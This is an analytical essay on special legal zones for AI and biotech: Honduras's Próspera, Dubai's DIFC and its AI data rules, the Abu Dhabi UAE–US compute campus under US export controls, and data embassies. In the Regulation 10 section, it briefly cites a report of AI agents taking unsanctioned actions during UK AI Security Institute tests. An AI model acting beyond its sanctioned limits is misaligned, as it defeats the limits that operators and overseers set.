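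The attorney general, Dagoberto Aspra, who represents the state, sided with the Court. In September he filed a criminal complaint alleging treason and usurpation of public functions against Colindres and Alberto Hernández Franks, whom Próspera had just sworn in as its "civil prosecutor". *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera* (Quintero, 2026) reports Aspra's argument that no appointment made under an annulled law can be valid. Public prosecutors have to decide whether to bring charges. Próspera responded by proposing talks that would include the attorney general's office (El Heraldo, *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR*, 2026).

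Within about two months, one part of the government signed an agreement with Colindres and another accused him of treason for acting in much the same role. The agreement is probably worth less to a prospective investor than it looks, because a minister can cooperate with Próspera but can't overrule the Supreme Court. In the guide *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026*, Cruz (2026) warns that the zones "remain legally void". The company's request to have its rights restored faces the same problem, since even a willing president might need a new constitutional basis to grant it.

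Aspra also said that the arbitrators planned to visit Roatán and La Ceiba in October to inspect what the companies had built. The inspection would bear directly on damages, because the arbitrators have to compare a plan for a city with what has been built.

### A biotechnology zone with some plans for AI

Press reports from 2024 put Próspera at around 2,000 residents and a little over 200 registered businesses. The resident count includes e-residents, who sign up online and don't need to live there, and the business count includes companies that do their work elsewhere. The investment figure is firmer, though it comes from Honduras Próspera, which has an obvious interest in presenting the project as successful until the repeal. The company says it raised more than $166 million and had been on course to invest $500 million by 2025, and it blames the government for the shortfall.

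Companies working on AI are among those registered, but registration shows little about where their engineers or computers are. The zone also has some small-scale robotic manufacturing of building components. The most significant plan is for data centres at Satuyé, the site at La Ceiba. Pineda lists them among the investments Próspera intends to promote, along with energy, tourism, property and creative industries. In its memorial, the company had presented Satuyé mainly as an industrial port for manufacturing goods close to the American market, with expected investment of $5 billion over ten years.

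Biotechnology is much further along, and clinics already treat patients in the zone. In July 2026 the developer agreed to work with a subsidiary of the German company Merck KGaA on biotechnology projects, according to La Prensa's *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación* (2026). El Heraldo's *Próspera Biohub anuncia intención de Merck Life Science para impulsar biotecnología* (2026) describes only a statement of intent. The aim is a regional centre for making biological products and developing new therapies.

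This pattern fits what each industry needs. The biggest obstacle for a start-up with an experimental therapy may be getting permission, which Próspera offers. The laboratory can be small, and patients can fly in and out. A large data centre depends more on electricity, and Roatán has only a small grid of its own. The mainland site would give access to the national grid, but the state power company has long struggled with debt and heavy losses of electricity, and the government is now splitting up the sector. A data centre's owner would also have to put expensive equipment on land whose legal status is in dispute. Honduras Próspera itself says that doubts about title could make its assets worthless.

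Próspera is not an AI-rich enclave, and it would need the Honduran state's cooperation to become one, however much formal autonomy it had. This does not rule out a modest data centre at Satuyé, perhaps one serving Central America.

### The neighbours' case and the developers'

The developers argue that Honduras has failed to attract investment because nobody trusts its institutions, and that Próspera offered better ones without forcing them on anybody, since landowners could choose whether to join and residents whether to move in. Honduras Próspera says the zone, where the law required 90 percent of workers to be Honduran, has created thousands of jobs. It also says that 40 percent of Crawfish Rock, the neighboring village on Roatán, depends on the zone, and that the company has provided running water, English classes and school transport there.

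These figures come from a party to a lawsuit, and "thousands of jobs" could include much short-term construction work. But they shouldn't be dismissed, because some villagers have clearly gained, and several gave statements supporting the company. The company also cites a 2022 poll in which only 3 percent of Castro's voters named opposition to the ZEDEs as a main reason for their vote. This is much weaker evidence, because people can dislike a policy without it deciding their vote, and every party in Congress supported the repeal.

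Entry to the zone was voluntary, but that gave no say to the people already living next door. Many in Crawfish Rock, a community of English-speaking Black islanders, feared losing their land. The ZEDE law allowed the state to expropriate property for a zone and let Congress approve zones in thinly populated coastal areas without a local referendum. Honduras Próspera promised never to accept expropriated land. There is no sign that it broke this promise, but a village that depends on a company for water and work would struggle to enforce one.

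The dispute at Satuyé is about consultation. The Garífuna, an Afro-Indigenous people, live along this coast, and the site shares its name with one of their historical heroes. Pineda argues that the data centres and other projects are going ahead on Indigenous territory without prior consultation, and that they would compete with local people for already scarce water, energy and roads. Honduras has ratified the international convention that requires governments to consult Indigenous peoples about such projects. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has ruled against the country more than once over Garífuna land, so the community has reasons for distrust unrelated to Próspera.

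In July 2026, Indigenous leaders in La Mosquitia, in eastern Honduras, raised similar objections to a newer project, according to Política Argentina's *Ciudad "autónoma" en Honduras* (2026). They complained that a company called New Land had promoted a "Ciudad Blanca Tech Park" there without consulting them, and they compared the project to the ZEDEs.

These communities have no formal role in the arbitration because only the companies and the state are parties. ICSID records that three outside applicants asked in January 2025 to take part as friends of the court. The tribunal turned them down for the time being.

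## Dubai's free zones

The Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) offers companies much of what Próspera's founders wanted, including imported commercial law, foreign judges and low taxes. But a private company runs Próspera, while the Dubai government created the DIFC in 2004, owns it and chooses its leaders. The district covers only about 110 acres. By mid-2026 it had 10,018 active companies, according to EconoTimes' *Dubai Financial Center Counts 1,134 Regulated Firms as Abu Dhabi Assets Grow* (2026).

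### Three layers of law

Dubai is one of the seven emirates of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Federal law covers crime, immigration and most civil and commercial matters. Dubai's ruler, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, makes emirate law on subjects such as business licences and land. Dubai also has its own courts, which work in Arabic.

The free zones add a third layer. Dubai opened the first in 1985 at Jebel Ali, next to its port, and now has more than 20. In most of them, a zone authority registers and licenses companies, but federal civil and commercial law still applies and the ordinary Dubai courts hear disputes.

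Foreign banks wanted a legal system they already knew. In 2004 the United Arab Emirates amended its constitution and passed a law exempting financial free zones from federal civil and commercial law, but not from criminal law or the rules on money laundering. Dubai could then write new commercial law for the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), mostly on English models. DIFC law determines what a DIFC company owes if it defaults on a loan, but if its director committed fraud to get the loan, the Dubai police investigate and an ordinary criminal court hears the case.

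### How the DIFC's courts reach outside the zone

The Supreme Legislation Committee in the Emirate of Dubai's *Law No. (2) of 2025 Concerning Dubai International Financial Centre Courts* (2025) sets out the courts' current powers. They work in English and have exclusive jurisdiction over civil, commercial and employment claims involving DIFC companies. Businesses from anywhere else can choose them in a written contract. Many of the judges come from common-law countries such as England and Australia. (The law itself is in Arabic, and the Arabic text prevails if the English translation differs.)

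Suppose a DIFC court orders a company to pay $2 million, and the company's only asset is a warehouse elsewhere in Dubai. The winner needs a final judgment, an official Arabic translation and a formal letter from the DIFC court asking the Dubai courts for help. A Dubai enforcement judge can then enforce the judgment against the warehouse, but may not reopen the merits of the case.

Creditors also use this route to enforce foreign judgments in the rest of Dubai, by first bringing them to the DIFC. Hadef & Partners, a law firm, describes a dispute over English judgments concerning a Dubai property outside the zone. The defendant argued unsuccessfully that the DIFC court had no power to enforce them unless there were assets inside the zone.

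A separate tribunal settles conflicts between the two court systems, and it doesn't always favour the DIFC. Akin Gump's *New DIFC Court Law* (2026) describes a case in which one party asked the DIFC courts to enforce an arbitration award made elsewhere in Dubai while the other asked the Dubai courts to annul it. The tribunal suspended the DIFC proceedings because the dispute had no connection to the zone. This is only one decision, but it may give a losing party a way to delay payment.

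The DIFC courts have no criminal powers. They refer suspected crimes to Dubai's attorney general, and the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys notes that the courts can't imprison anyone for contempt.

### Counting AI companies

The DIFC attracts AI companies with a subsidised licence, shared offices in its Dubai AI Campus and hundreds of banks and investment firms nearby as possible customers. The UAE has no personal income tax, and it offers some skilled specialists ten-year "golden visas" that don't depend on an employer.

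The largest published figure comes from Emarat Al Youm's *2000 شركة ذكاء اصطناعي وتكنولوجيا مالية في «دبي المالي العالمي»* (2026), which reported 2,000 AI and financial technology companies in the DIFC on 4 November. That total would include a payments app with no AI. Al Bayan's *«دبي المالي العالمي» يستقطب 2200 شركة جديدة خلال 9 أشهر بنمو 26 %* (2026) reported that about 500 of these companies had joined in the previous 12 months, and that the zone as a whole added 2,200 companies in nine months.

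The count for the AI Campus is narrower. Arif Amiri, the DIFC Authority's chief executive, said in Sky News Arabia's *"دبي المالي العالمي" يستهدف الوصول إلى 1000 شركة للذكاء الاصطناعي بحلول 2030* that the campus had reached its target of 500 companies two years early. The National's *Sheikh Hamdan approves targets for Dubai's AI campus to attract 1,000 firms* (2026) reports that on 26 October 2026 Dubai's crown prince approved new targets of 1,000 companies and 5,000 jobs by 2030. These targets average five jobs per company, so Dubai expects either that most of the companies will be tiny or that their staff will work elsewhere.

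All of these figures count registrations, so they have the same weakness as Próspera's. Only 1,134 of the DIFC's companies in mid-2026 were regulated financial firms. The others include law firms and restaurants, but also holding companies and family foundations that exist mainly to own assets. Still, demand for a DIFC address seems strong. *DIFC posts record first-half performance despite war uncertainty* (Khan, 2026) reported record results for a period in which war damaged data centres elsewhere in the Gulf.

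The campus also plans a new building of about 9,300 square metres with systems ready for AI chips, according to TradeArabia's *Dubai AI Campus to build new 100,000-sq-ft facility in DIFC*. At that size it would be an office block with some computing in it, while the country's giant compute campus is under construction in Abu Dhabi. For now the DIFC looks like a dense cluster of companies that sell and use AI, with little sign that anyone trains the most advanced models there.

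### Regulation 10, clause by clause

The DIFC can write its own data protection law, and in September 2023 it used that law to regulate AI. The text, available in AGORA's *DIFC Data Protection Regulations, Regulation 10* (2023), covers any "autonomous or semi-autonomous" system that can process personal data and produce output from it. The rule does not cover systems that handle no personal data, even dangerous ones.

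Clause 10.1 defines who is responsible. The "deployer" is whoever directs the system or benefits from it, even if someone else hosts it. The "operator" runs it on the deployer's behalf. If a DIFC bank has an outside company run an AI that assesses loan applications, the bank is the deployer and the company is the operator. Clyde & Co's *DIFC enacts landmark regulation for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems* (2023) explains that the drafters chose these roles because ordinary data law depends on who controls the processing, which may be unclear when a machine makes the choices.

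Clause 10.2 requires the bank to show applicants a notice when they first use its website. The notice must explain what the AI does with personal data, whether it can set new purposes for itself, what limits people have placed on it and how the bank uses its output. People affected can ask for evidence that the system calls in a human when it might discriminate unfairly. The bank must also keep a register of its uses of AI and the outsiders who receive the data. It may redact trade secrets, but the DIFC's Commissioner of Data Protection can demand the full version.

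Under Clause 10.3, a system may be used only if its designers have made it ethical, fair, transparent, secure and accountable. A commercial system may define its own purposes only within principles and limits that humans have set. If an AI agent told to increase sales decided to analyse customers' private messages, for instance, the company would have to show that the limits allowed this. Such limits are easier to write than to enforce. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) mentions 19 cases in which AI agents took unsanctioned actions during ten test runs at the UK AI Security Institute.

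The rules are strictest for high-risk processing, which includes new technology that materially increases the risk to people's rights. Vanta, a compliance software company, gives credit scoring and automated hiring as examples. Commercial use is illegal unless four conditions hold:

- the Commissioner has set audit and certification requirements for such systems
- the system meets them
- it processes personal data only for purposes that humans have defined or approved
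- the deployer or operator has appointed an Autonomous Systems Officer to oversee it

Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation in the DIFC* (2026) lists conditions like these as alternatives, but the regulation joins them with "and". High-risk commercial use was therefore banned until the Commissioner had issued the requirements. Advisers disagree on whether that has happened. Mayer Brown was still expecting the requirements in January 2026, while Waystone's *A Guide to AI Regulation in the DIFC* tells companies to get certified under a scheme the Commissioner has established.

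There is also little sign of enforcement against AI. Vanta and Noqta (2026) both date full enforcement from January 2026, and Noqta puts fines at roughly $25,000 and up. But the figures in DIFC's *Supervision & Enforcement* stop in 2025 and don't separate Regulation 10 from other rules, so they don't show how strictly it is enforced. They show 331 inspections in 2024, three investigations (all still pending) and 64 decisions imposing administrative fines. Companies usually incur those fines for basic failures such as not renewing a notification or not answering an inquiry. The Commissioner may have acted on AI in private.

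The Commissioner is also in an awkward position. DIFC's *Frequently Asked Questions* names Jacques Visser as Commissioner, and DIFC's 2026 consultation lists him as chief legal officer of the DIFC Authority, which is trying to attract another 500 AI companies.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Amendments to the DIFC's data law in July 2025 clarified that it binds companies incorporated in the zone even when they process data elsewhere, according to Baker McKenzie. An AI start-up incorporated there therefore can't escape the law by putting its servers in another country. The DIFC didn't adopt a proposal to cover outside companies that only sell to people in the zone or monitor them, Hadef & Partners say, so the law's reach is narrower than that of the European Union's data law. Conventus Law's *UAE* (2025) reports that individuals also gained the right to sue over breaches, which could allow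 enforcement without the Commissioner.

In June 2026 the DIFC proposed changes to Regulation 10. Hadef & Partners (2026) explain that designers would have to consider safety, including the risk of physical harm, and that a robot or other device would have to make its privacy notice available by voice or some other common means. A new Regulation 11 would let the Commissioner accept certificates from other countries' schemes. Próspera similarly borrows foreign rules, but under Regulation 11 a foreign certifier would also have examined the system. Hadef & Partners don't consider the changes a major restructuring, although the DIFC now describes itself as an "AI-native jurisdiction", according to Gulf News' *Proposed changes focus on AI systems, certification and data governance* (2026).

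None of this regulates the training of powerful models as such. Many jurisdictions outside the EU also lack such rules. Of the 20 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

Since 2025, companies that sell AI to Dubai's government have needed a separate "Dubai AI Seal", which the emirate awards after checking that a company is licensed and does AI work. The seal is probably a better test of a company's activity than DIFC registration.

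### Why the ruler allows a separate legal system

Dubai has little oil left and depends on trade, property, tourism and finance, so it needs foreign companies more than its neighbours do. The DIFC brings in rent, fees and well-paid residents. It also lets the ruler offer foreigners English-style commercial law without changing the law for everyone else.

The ruler risks little by doing so. The DIFC has no police force and gets its electricity, water and visas from outside. Its president is one of the ruler's sons, and the ruler appoints its judges by decree. Under the 2025 law, he can remove a judge only for incapacity or misconduct after an inquiry, but he sets up the committee that holds the inquiry, and he could replace the law.

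He has used this power abruptly before. In September 2021 he issued a decree that abolished the DIFC's arbitration institute, which ran a popular centre jointly with the London Court of International Arbitration, and moved its work to another Dubai body. Companies had named the centre in long-term contracts, and they got no warning. They didn't leave in large numbers, perhaps because the courts stayed in place and the London institution agreed to finish existing cases.

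Lant Pritchett objected that good governments don't need charter cities and bad ones will plunder them. Dubai is a fairly strong counterexample, since it has kept two commercial legal systems side by side for more than 20 years. The ruling family would lose a great deal by scaring companies away, and it doesn't face elections that could bring an opponent of the zones to power, as happened in Honduras. This also makes the model hard to copy, because an elected government can own its zones, as Dubai does, but can't promise that the same rulers will be in charge in 30 years. Investors in Dubai still depend on the family's interests not changing.

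### Joining the zones to the mainland

Dubai has been reducing the separation between its free zones and the rest of the emirate, known locally as the mainland. Full foreign ownership used to be the zones' main advantage, because mainland companies usually needed an Emirati majority owner. The UAE dropped that requirement for most businesses in 2021, extending the zones' privilege to the rest of the country, much as China did with Shenzhen's.

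Free-zone companies traditionally couldn't do business on the mainland without a separate licence or a local distributor. In October 2025 Dubai introduced a permit that lets them work there in unregulated fields such as technology and consulting, and bid for government contracts. It costs 5,000 dirhams (about $1,360) for six months. Financial firms licensed in the Dubai International Financial Centre aren't eligible. With the permit, an AI start-up in a free zone can sell to a mainland hospital without setting up a second company, but it has to keep separate accounts for that work and pay tax on the profit.

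The federal corporate tax, introduced in 2023, takes 9 percent of profits above 375,000 dirhams (about $102,000). Free-zone companies still pay nothing on certain kinds of income, including some earnings from patents and software they developed themselves, but an AI consultancy with mainland customers would normally pay the 9 percent. Since 2025 the UAE has also applied the global minimum tax to the largest multinationals, including those in the zones. Dubai's zones now offer less of a tax advantage, so their courts and quick licensing matter more.

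### Drafting laws with AI

The federal government has also begun using AI in its own work. In April 2025 the cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to build a system that links federal and emirate laws with court rulings, government procedures and public services. The system is supposed to track the effects of laws and suggest amendments for officials to consider. Sheikh Mohammed, also the UAE's prime minister, announced that a "National AI System" would join the cabinet as a non-voting adviser from January 2026. Dubai approved its own programme for AI agents that year, according to Gulf News' *Sheikh Hamdan approves new digital economy initiatives*.

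The government expected the drafting system to make lawmaking up to 70 percent faster, but officials seem to have published little about which laws the system has changed or what mistakes it has made. Speed is also a questionable measure of success because the cabinet could already pass laws quickly. The Federal National Council, half of whose members are elected by a limited group of citizens, can discuss bills but can't block them, so few people outside the government can catch a bad suggestion from the system. The DIFC is more open, and gave the public 30 days to comment on the changes to Regulation 10.

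### Speech, politics and migrant labour

Federal criminal law, including its limits on speech, applies in every free zone. People can go to prison for spreading "rumours" online or damaging the state's reputation, and an AI researcher in the DIFC is no freer to criticise the government than anyone else in Dubai. The DIFC courts can also fine people who insult or publicly defame the courts themselves, including on social media. In September 2025 the UAE's media regulator warned against using AI to depict public figures or national symbols without approval, which affects any company offering an image generator.

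The zones have no elected councils, whereas Próspera's council is partly elected. Foreigners, who make up almost nine-tenths of the UAE's population, can't vote, and the country bans political parties. Romer's argument that people consent to a zone's rules by moving there holds fairly well for a highly paid engineer who could easily work in London instead.

It applies much less well to the migrants who build and clean the offices. The DIFC's employment law protects staff of DIFC companies, who can take complaints to its courts. A cleaner in the same building who works for a mainland contractor comes under federal labour law. Neither can join a trade union, because the UAE doesn't allow them. Many low-paid migrants arrive in debt to recruiters, and some employers confiscate passports even though this is illegal. These workers' residence permits normally depend on their employer, so a worker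 who complains may lose both the job and the right to stay. An AI specialist with a golden visa can resign and look for another job, because the visa doesn't depend on an employer.

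## The Abu Dhabi compute campus and data embassies

The backers of the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi want it to hold more AI computing than any other site outside the United States. They have announced no separate legal system for it, unlike the financial centre in neighbouring Dubai, which has its own courts and commercial law but little computing. The campus's special rules come from American export law and from contracts with American companies.

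### Five gigawatts planned, two buildings finished

President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled the campus on 15 May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a ten-square-mile site with 5 gigawatts of data centres, powered by nuclear, solar and gas. Nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the site, close enough for American cloud companies to serve them without much delay. At full capacity the campus could use a quarter as much electricity as the whole UAE does now, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

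G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project, and its subsidiary Khazna is building it. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, so the American tenants' landlord is very close to the state. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster costing about $30 billion. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it, with Nvidia, Cisco and Japan's SoftBank as partners. G42 was still discussing the other 4 gigawatts with American cloud companies in October 2025, as Maccioni (2025) reported for Reuters.

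The first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus are late. The head of the Abu Dhabi state investor Mubadala promised them for the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025), but Khazna did not announce that it had finished the two buildings until 8 December 2026, according to Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*. The buildings are now entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and servers, and crews are preparing for the next phase, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The UAE's embassy in Washington says the first advanced chips have arrived, according to Mujtaba's *200MW of US-UAE's Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*. About 4 percent of the planned 5 gigawatts therefore exists, and none of it seems to be serving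 customers yet.

That 4 percent is still a lot of computing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks data centres by satellite, estimates that the two buildings will cost $7.6 billion when equipped and have the computing power of about 253,000 Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip of 2023. In its optimistic scenario for reaching a full gigawatt, construction of eight more buildings would start in December 2025 and take a year and a half. If construction starts a year later and takes as long, Stargate UAE will reach 1 gigawatt in mid-2028 at the earliest.

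### From chip licences to a general permission

Until July 2026, Washington's main control over the campus was the export licence. A company that wanted to send advanced AI chips to the UAE had to apply to the Commerce Department, which could refuse, cap the number or attach conditions. In November 2025 the department cleared G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. At roughly two kilowatts per chip, counting the equipment around it, those chips would use about a third of the power capacity of the first two buildings. American companies needed their own licences for chips they installed at the campus.

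The department made the approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not specify them in its statement. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) suggested making them public. The 2025 announcement had been a little more specific, reserving the computing for large American cloud companies and other approved providers and promising stricter checks on customers' identities.

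Those checks matter because a Chinese company could use the campus's chips remotely by renting time on them through a front company. An inventory would eventually reveal smuggled chips, but remote use would send only data across a border. American officials took this risk seriously because of the UAE's close ties to China, and security concerns were still holding up a final deal in October 2025, according to Maccioni. In return for chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States.

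On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department gave up most of its case-by-case control. G42, its cloud company Core42 and American companies such as Amazon, Apple and xAI no longer need licences for AI chips in the UAE, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* (Freifeld, 2026). The Emirati government also gained licence-free access to a wide range of other sensitive technology, according to *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales* (Hawkins, 2026). The UAE is the first Arab state in A:5, the US export category for trusted partners, according to *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026). The department cited among its reasons Emirati help in the war with Iran and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States.

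The US government can still revoke the general permission. It often rewrites its AI export rules, and finalised another in November, as Combs (2026) reported in *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule*. But under a general permission, officials are more likely to learn of a problem once the chips are in Abu Dhabi, whereas a licence would let them stop a doubtful shipment before it left.

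The July rule also raised a question about whose interests the patron state was serving. Under the rule, the US government promised to "favorably review" chip applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had used a digital currency issued by a Trump family-affiliated company for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the rule and its risks to national security. This doesn't prove that the investment influenced the rule, but it does mean that outsiders can't assume American export decisions are based on a security assessment.

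### What each side could do in a dispute

Suppose American officials concluded that a Chinese military laboratory was renting time on the campus, and G42 denied it.

The US government could block shipments of new chips, but this would work slowly. The installed chips would run for years, although spare parts would become scarce and the campus would fall behind as Nvidia released better chips. The American operators could act much faster, either by choice or on US government orders. OpenAI could withdraw its models within hours, and Oracle could stop running its cloud software, but the chips would still work. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch, and if that is right, the US government could not turn off servers that someone else physically holds.

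The UAE's quickest move would be to cut power to the campus. That would force the Americans to find room elsewhere for whatever they were running, but it would also hurt the UAE. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said Stargate UAE will be able to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models.

Emirati forces could also seize the site, and no American guard force could realistically stop them. They would then have the chips and could run any openly available model on them. They might also try to get the weights of OpenAI's models, the numbers produced by training, which anyone with a copy can use to run the model. OpenAI could encrypt the stored weights and keep the keys in the United States. A model in use is harder to protect because the chips have to work on decrypted weights, and researchers with physical access to servers have broken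 some of the hardware protections meant to hide them. Keeping the most valuable models off the campus would be safest, but it would make the campus less useful to OpenAI.

The UAE would not need to seize the chips that G42 buys itself, because an Emirati company would already own them and they would be in an Emirati building. The July rule lets G42 buy more.

Seizure still seems very unlikely while the alliance holds. The UAE would lose its supply of new chips and put its American investments at risk of sanctions, and it relies on American forces for part of its defence. Smaller disputes are more plausible. Emirati police might demand a dissident's chat records that American law forbade the operator to hand over. Or a US court might order an American company to produce data stored in Abu Dhabi, as US law allows, even though Emirati law prohibited it. The operator's local staff could go to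 prison under Emirati law, and its headquarters would be subject to American courts.

### Iran's attacks on Gulf data centres

The most serious damage so far has come from a third country, Iran. After the United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026, it fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had hit Amazon for supporting the US military.

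AWS reported structural damage, lost power and, in some places, water damage from fighting the fires. It divides each region into "availability zones", groups of data centres kept apart so that one accident doesn't disable them all. On 15 September, six months after the strikes, AWS said it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The Bahrain region was damaged in several zones and effectively offline. Most customers had restarted in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach, and AWS said it was working to replace the equipment.

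Backups would help an AI company less, because it can't keep a spare $7.6 billion cluster on another continent alongside a copy of its model. It would also struggle to rent one quickly when chips are scarce.

In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has also targeted. Those troops may help defend the campus, but being near them also makes it more exposed to attack.

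Emirati officials are now revising the plan, according to six people who spoke to Reuters. The first phase would go ahead with some added protection, while the other 4 gigawatts would probably be spread across the country instead of built on one campus. Officials are considering interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls, and might put the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains in the north and north-east. It's unclear how close they are to a decision. G42 says work on the campus is progressing as planned.

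Spreading the sites out would make them harder to destroy, but a dispersed network would suit everyday use of AI better than training the largest models. Chips training a single model exchange data constantly and work best close together, while chips running a finished model for users can be far apart. Dispersal would also give American inspectors more places to check.

The war doesn't seem to have made Gulf governments less interested in building AI. State-backed companies kept building the Abu Dhabi campus after taking measures to protect workers at the height of the fighting, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). Saudi Arabia's Humain still plans more than 6 gigawatts of capacity. It is less clear whether foreign partners and insurers will accept the risk on the same terms as before.

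### Trump's threat of a tax on data centres abroad

On 20 November 2026 President Trump told reporters, "We're not going to allow companies to build data centers in other countries." He immediately added that companies could do so but would pay "a tremendous tax". Mollman (2026) reported in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* that he singled out a proposed data centre in Finland, which he said his administration would not allow. He argued that China would otherwise "take all of them". He gave no rate, date or list of companies and said he had not yet told his officials, as Daly and Cooper (2026) also reported in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*.

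No rule or order seems to have followed by early December. A new tax would normally need an act of Congress, and the US Constitution forbids taxing exports. The president could act faster by requiring chip licences again and refusing to grant them, but that would reverse his own government's July decision.

The effect on Abu Dhabi would depend on how the tax was worded. G42 is building the campus, so a tax on American companies that build abroad might not apply to it. A tax on American companies that operate or rent computing abroad would directly affect OpenAI and Oracle. Trump could plausibly exempt the campus, since he helped unveil it and didn't mention the UAE in the reported remarks. Even so, a company deciding whether to rent part of the remaining 4 gigawatts now has to consider that the US government might penalise it. Investors in Abu Dhabi don't face the electoral risk that Próspera's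 investors faced in Honduras, but American policy could change from one month to the next.

### An extension of American computing, or an asset outside American control

Supporters see the campus as American computing capacity located in the Gulf. The Middle East Institute describes the contest with China as a "compute marathon" that the country with the most computing will win, and argues that the United States should therefore add capacity abroad as well as at home. American companies would run the models and check the customers. The UAE would pay for much of the construction and supply the electricity, at a time when many American communities are turning against data centres. It would also have a strong interest in keeping Chinese companies out, since its supply of chips would depend on doing so.

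Critics see a strategic asset in a country that the United States doesn't control. An American contract can't stop Emirati soldiers from seizing the campus, and the UAE could improve its relations with China after the chips have arrived. The campus also gives the host unusual influence over American AI companies, because it can at least threaten to cut the power to a gigawatt of OpenAI's computing. Schwab and colleagues describe most countries without a leading AI developer as having to govern models built elsewhere, by companies they can't license or tax.

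Much of the disagreement is about what would happen without the campus. If the same chips would otherwise go into American data centres, sending them to Abu Dhabi exposes them to Iranian drones and Emirati pressure for little benefit. The case for the campus is much stronger if power shortages and local opposition would delay the chips' use in the United States, or if the UAE would turn to Chinese suppliers. Trump and the Middle East Institute both start from competition with China but reach opposite conclusions, because he assumes data centres abroad replace American ones, while the institute assumes they add to them.

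The supporters' view fits the first 200 megawatts fairly well, since the United States could lose two buildings and keep its lead in AI. It would fit a finished 5-gigawatt network less well, especially if G42 owned a large share of the chips. The risk therefore depends less on total capacity than on who owns the chips and which models the operators keep there.

### Data embassies

Even in the supporters' version, American law has no formal standing in the UAE. A data embassy is meant to fix that problem. It is a data centre in one country that is governed, by agreement, under another country's law.

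Estonia set up the first data embassy in Luxembourg. Estonia's government keeps most of its records only in digital form, and it suffered a large wave of cyberattacks in 2007. Under a 2017 agreement, it keeps copies of essential databases, such as the population and land registers, in a data centre belonging to Luxembourg's government. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the Estonian area without permission, and its courts can't order a search or seizure there. If an invader occupied Estonia, the government in exile could still use the copies to show who owned each house.

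The agreement borrows from the rules for ordinary embassies but is a separate treaty, because the 1961 Vienna Convention on diplomatic relations wasn't written for server rooms. It works partly because Luxembourg has almost nothing to gain from breaking it. Estonia and Luxembourg are allies in the European Union and NATO, and the databases are worth far more to Estonia than to anyone else. A host would have more to gain from breaking an agreement that covered AI chips, because it could use the chips itself.

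Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, which it published for consultation in April 2025, is much broader. It would let foreign governments and companies run data centres in the kingdom under foreign law, in three forms.

| Type of hub | Who would use it | Whose law and courts |
|---|---|---|
| Private hub | A foreign government, for its own data and systems | That government's, with immunities set by a treaty with Saudi Arabia |
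| Extended hub | A company operating with a foreign government's agreement, and its customers | That foreign country's, as far as its treaty with Saudi Arabia provides |
| Virtual hub | A cloud company's customers, with no treaty for the particular site | For customers' data, those of a foreign country that Saudi Arabia has approved; Saudi courts would help enforce their orders |

The private hub is closest to Estonia's arrangement. The virtual hub is the most commercial, because an ordinary company could use it. If a German hospital stored patient records in a virtual hub under German law, a German court could order the cloud company to release or delete them, and a Saudi court would be expected to help. The cloud company would still need Saudi permits and electricity for its building. Unlike Dubai's financial centre, a Saudi hub would send data disputes to foreign courts.

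This would settle some of the smaller conflicts an AI company could face in Abu Dhabi, such as which country's police can demand chat records. It would help much less in a serious crisis, because the foreign court's order would have effect only if the Saudi government was willing to obey it, and the kingdom could cut the power without touching anyone's data.

Estonia put its data abroad to protect it from a war at home, but storing data abroad can also expose it to a war in the host country. Bahrain passed a law in 2018 that lets foreign customers of its data centres keep their data under their own countries' law. That may have reassured companies worried about Bahraini judges, but it didn't protect the AWS sites there when Iranian drones hit them.

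### The planned zone in Luzon

The United States is also backing a new industrial zone on Luzon, the main island of the Philippines, under Pax Silica, an American programme to secure supply chains for AI and critical materials. The UAE is also a member of the programme. The zone was announced in 2026 and is still only planned. It would have roughly 4,000 acres of high-tech manufacturing, which makes it closer to a factory zone than to a compute campus.

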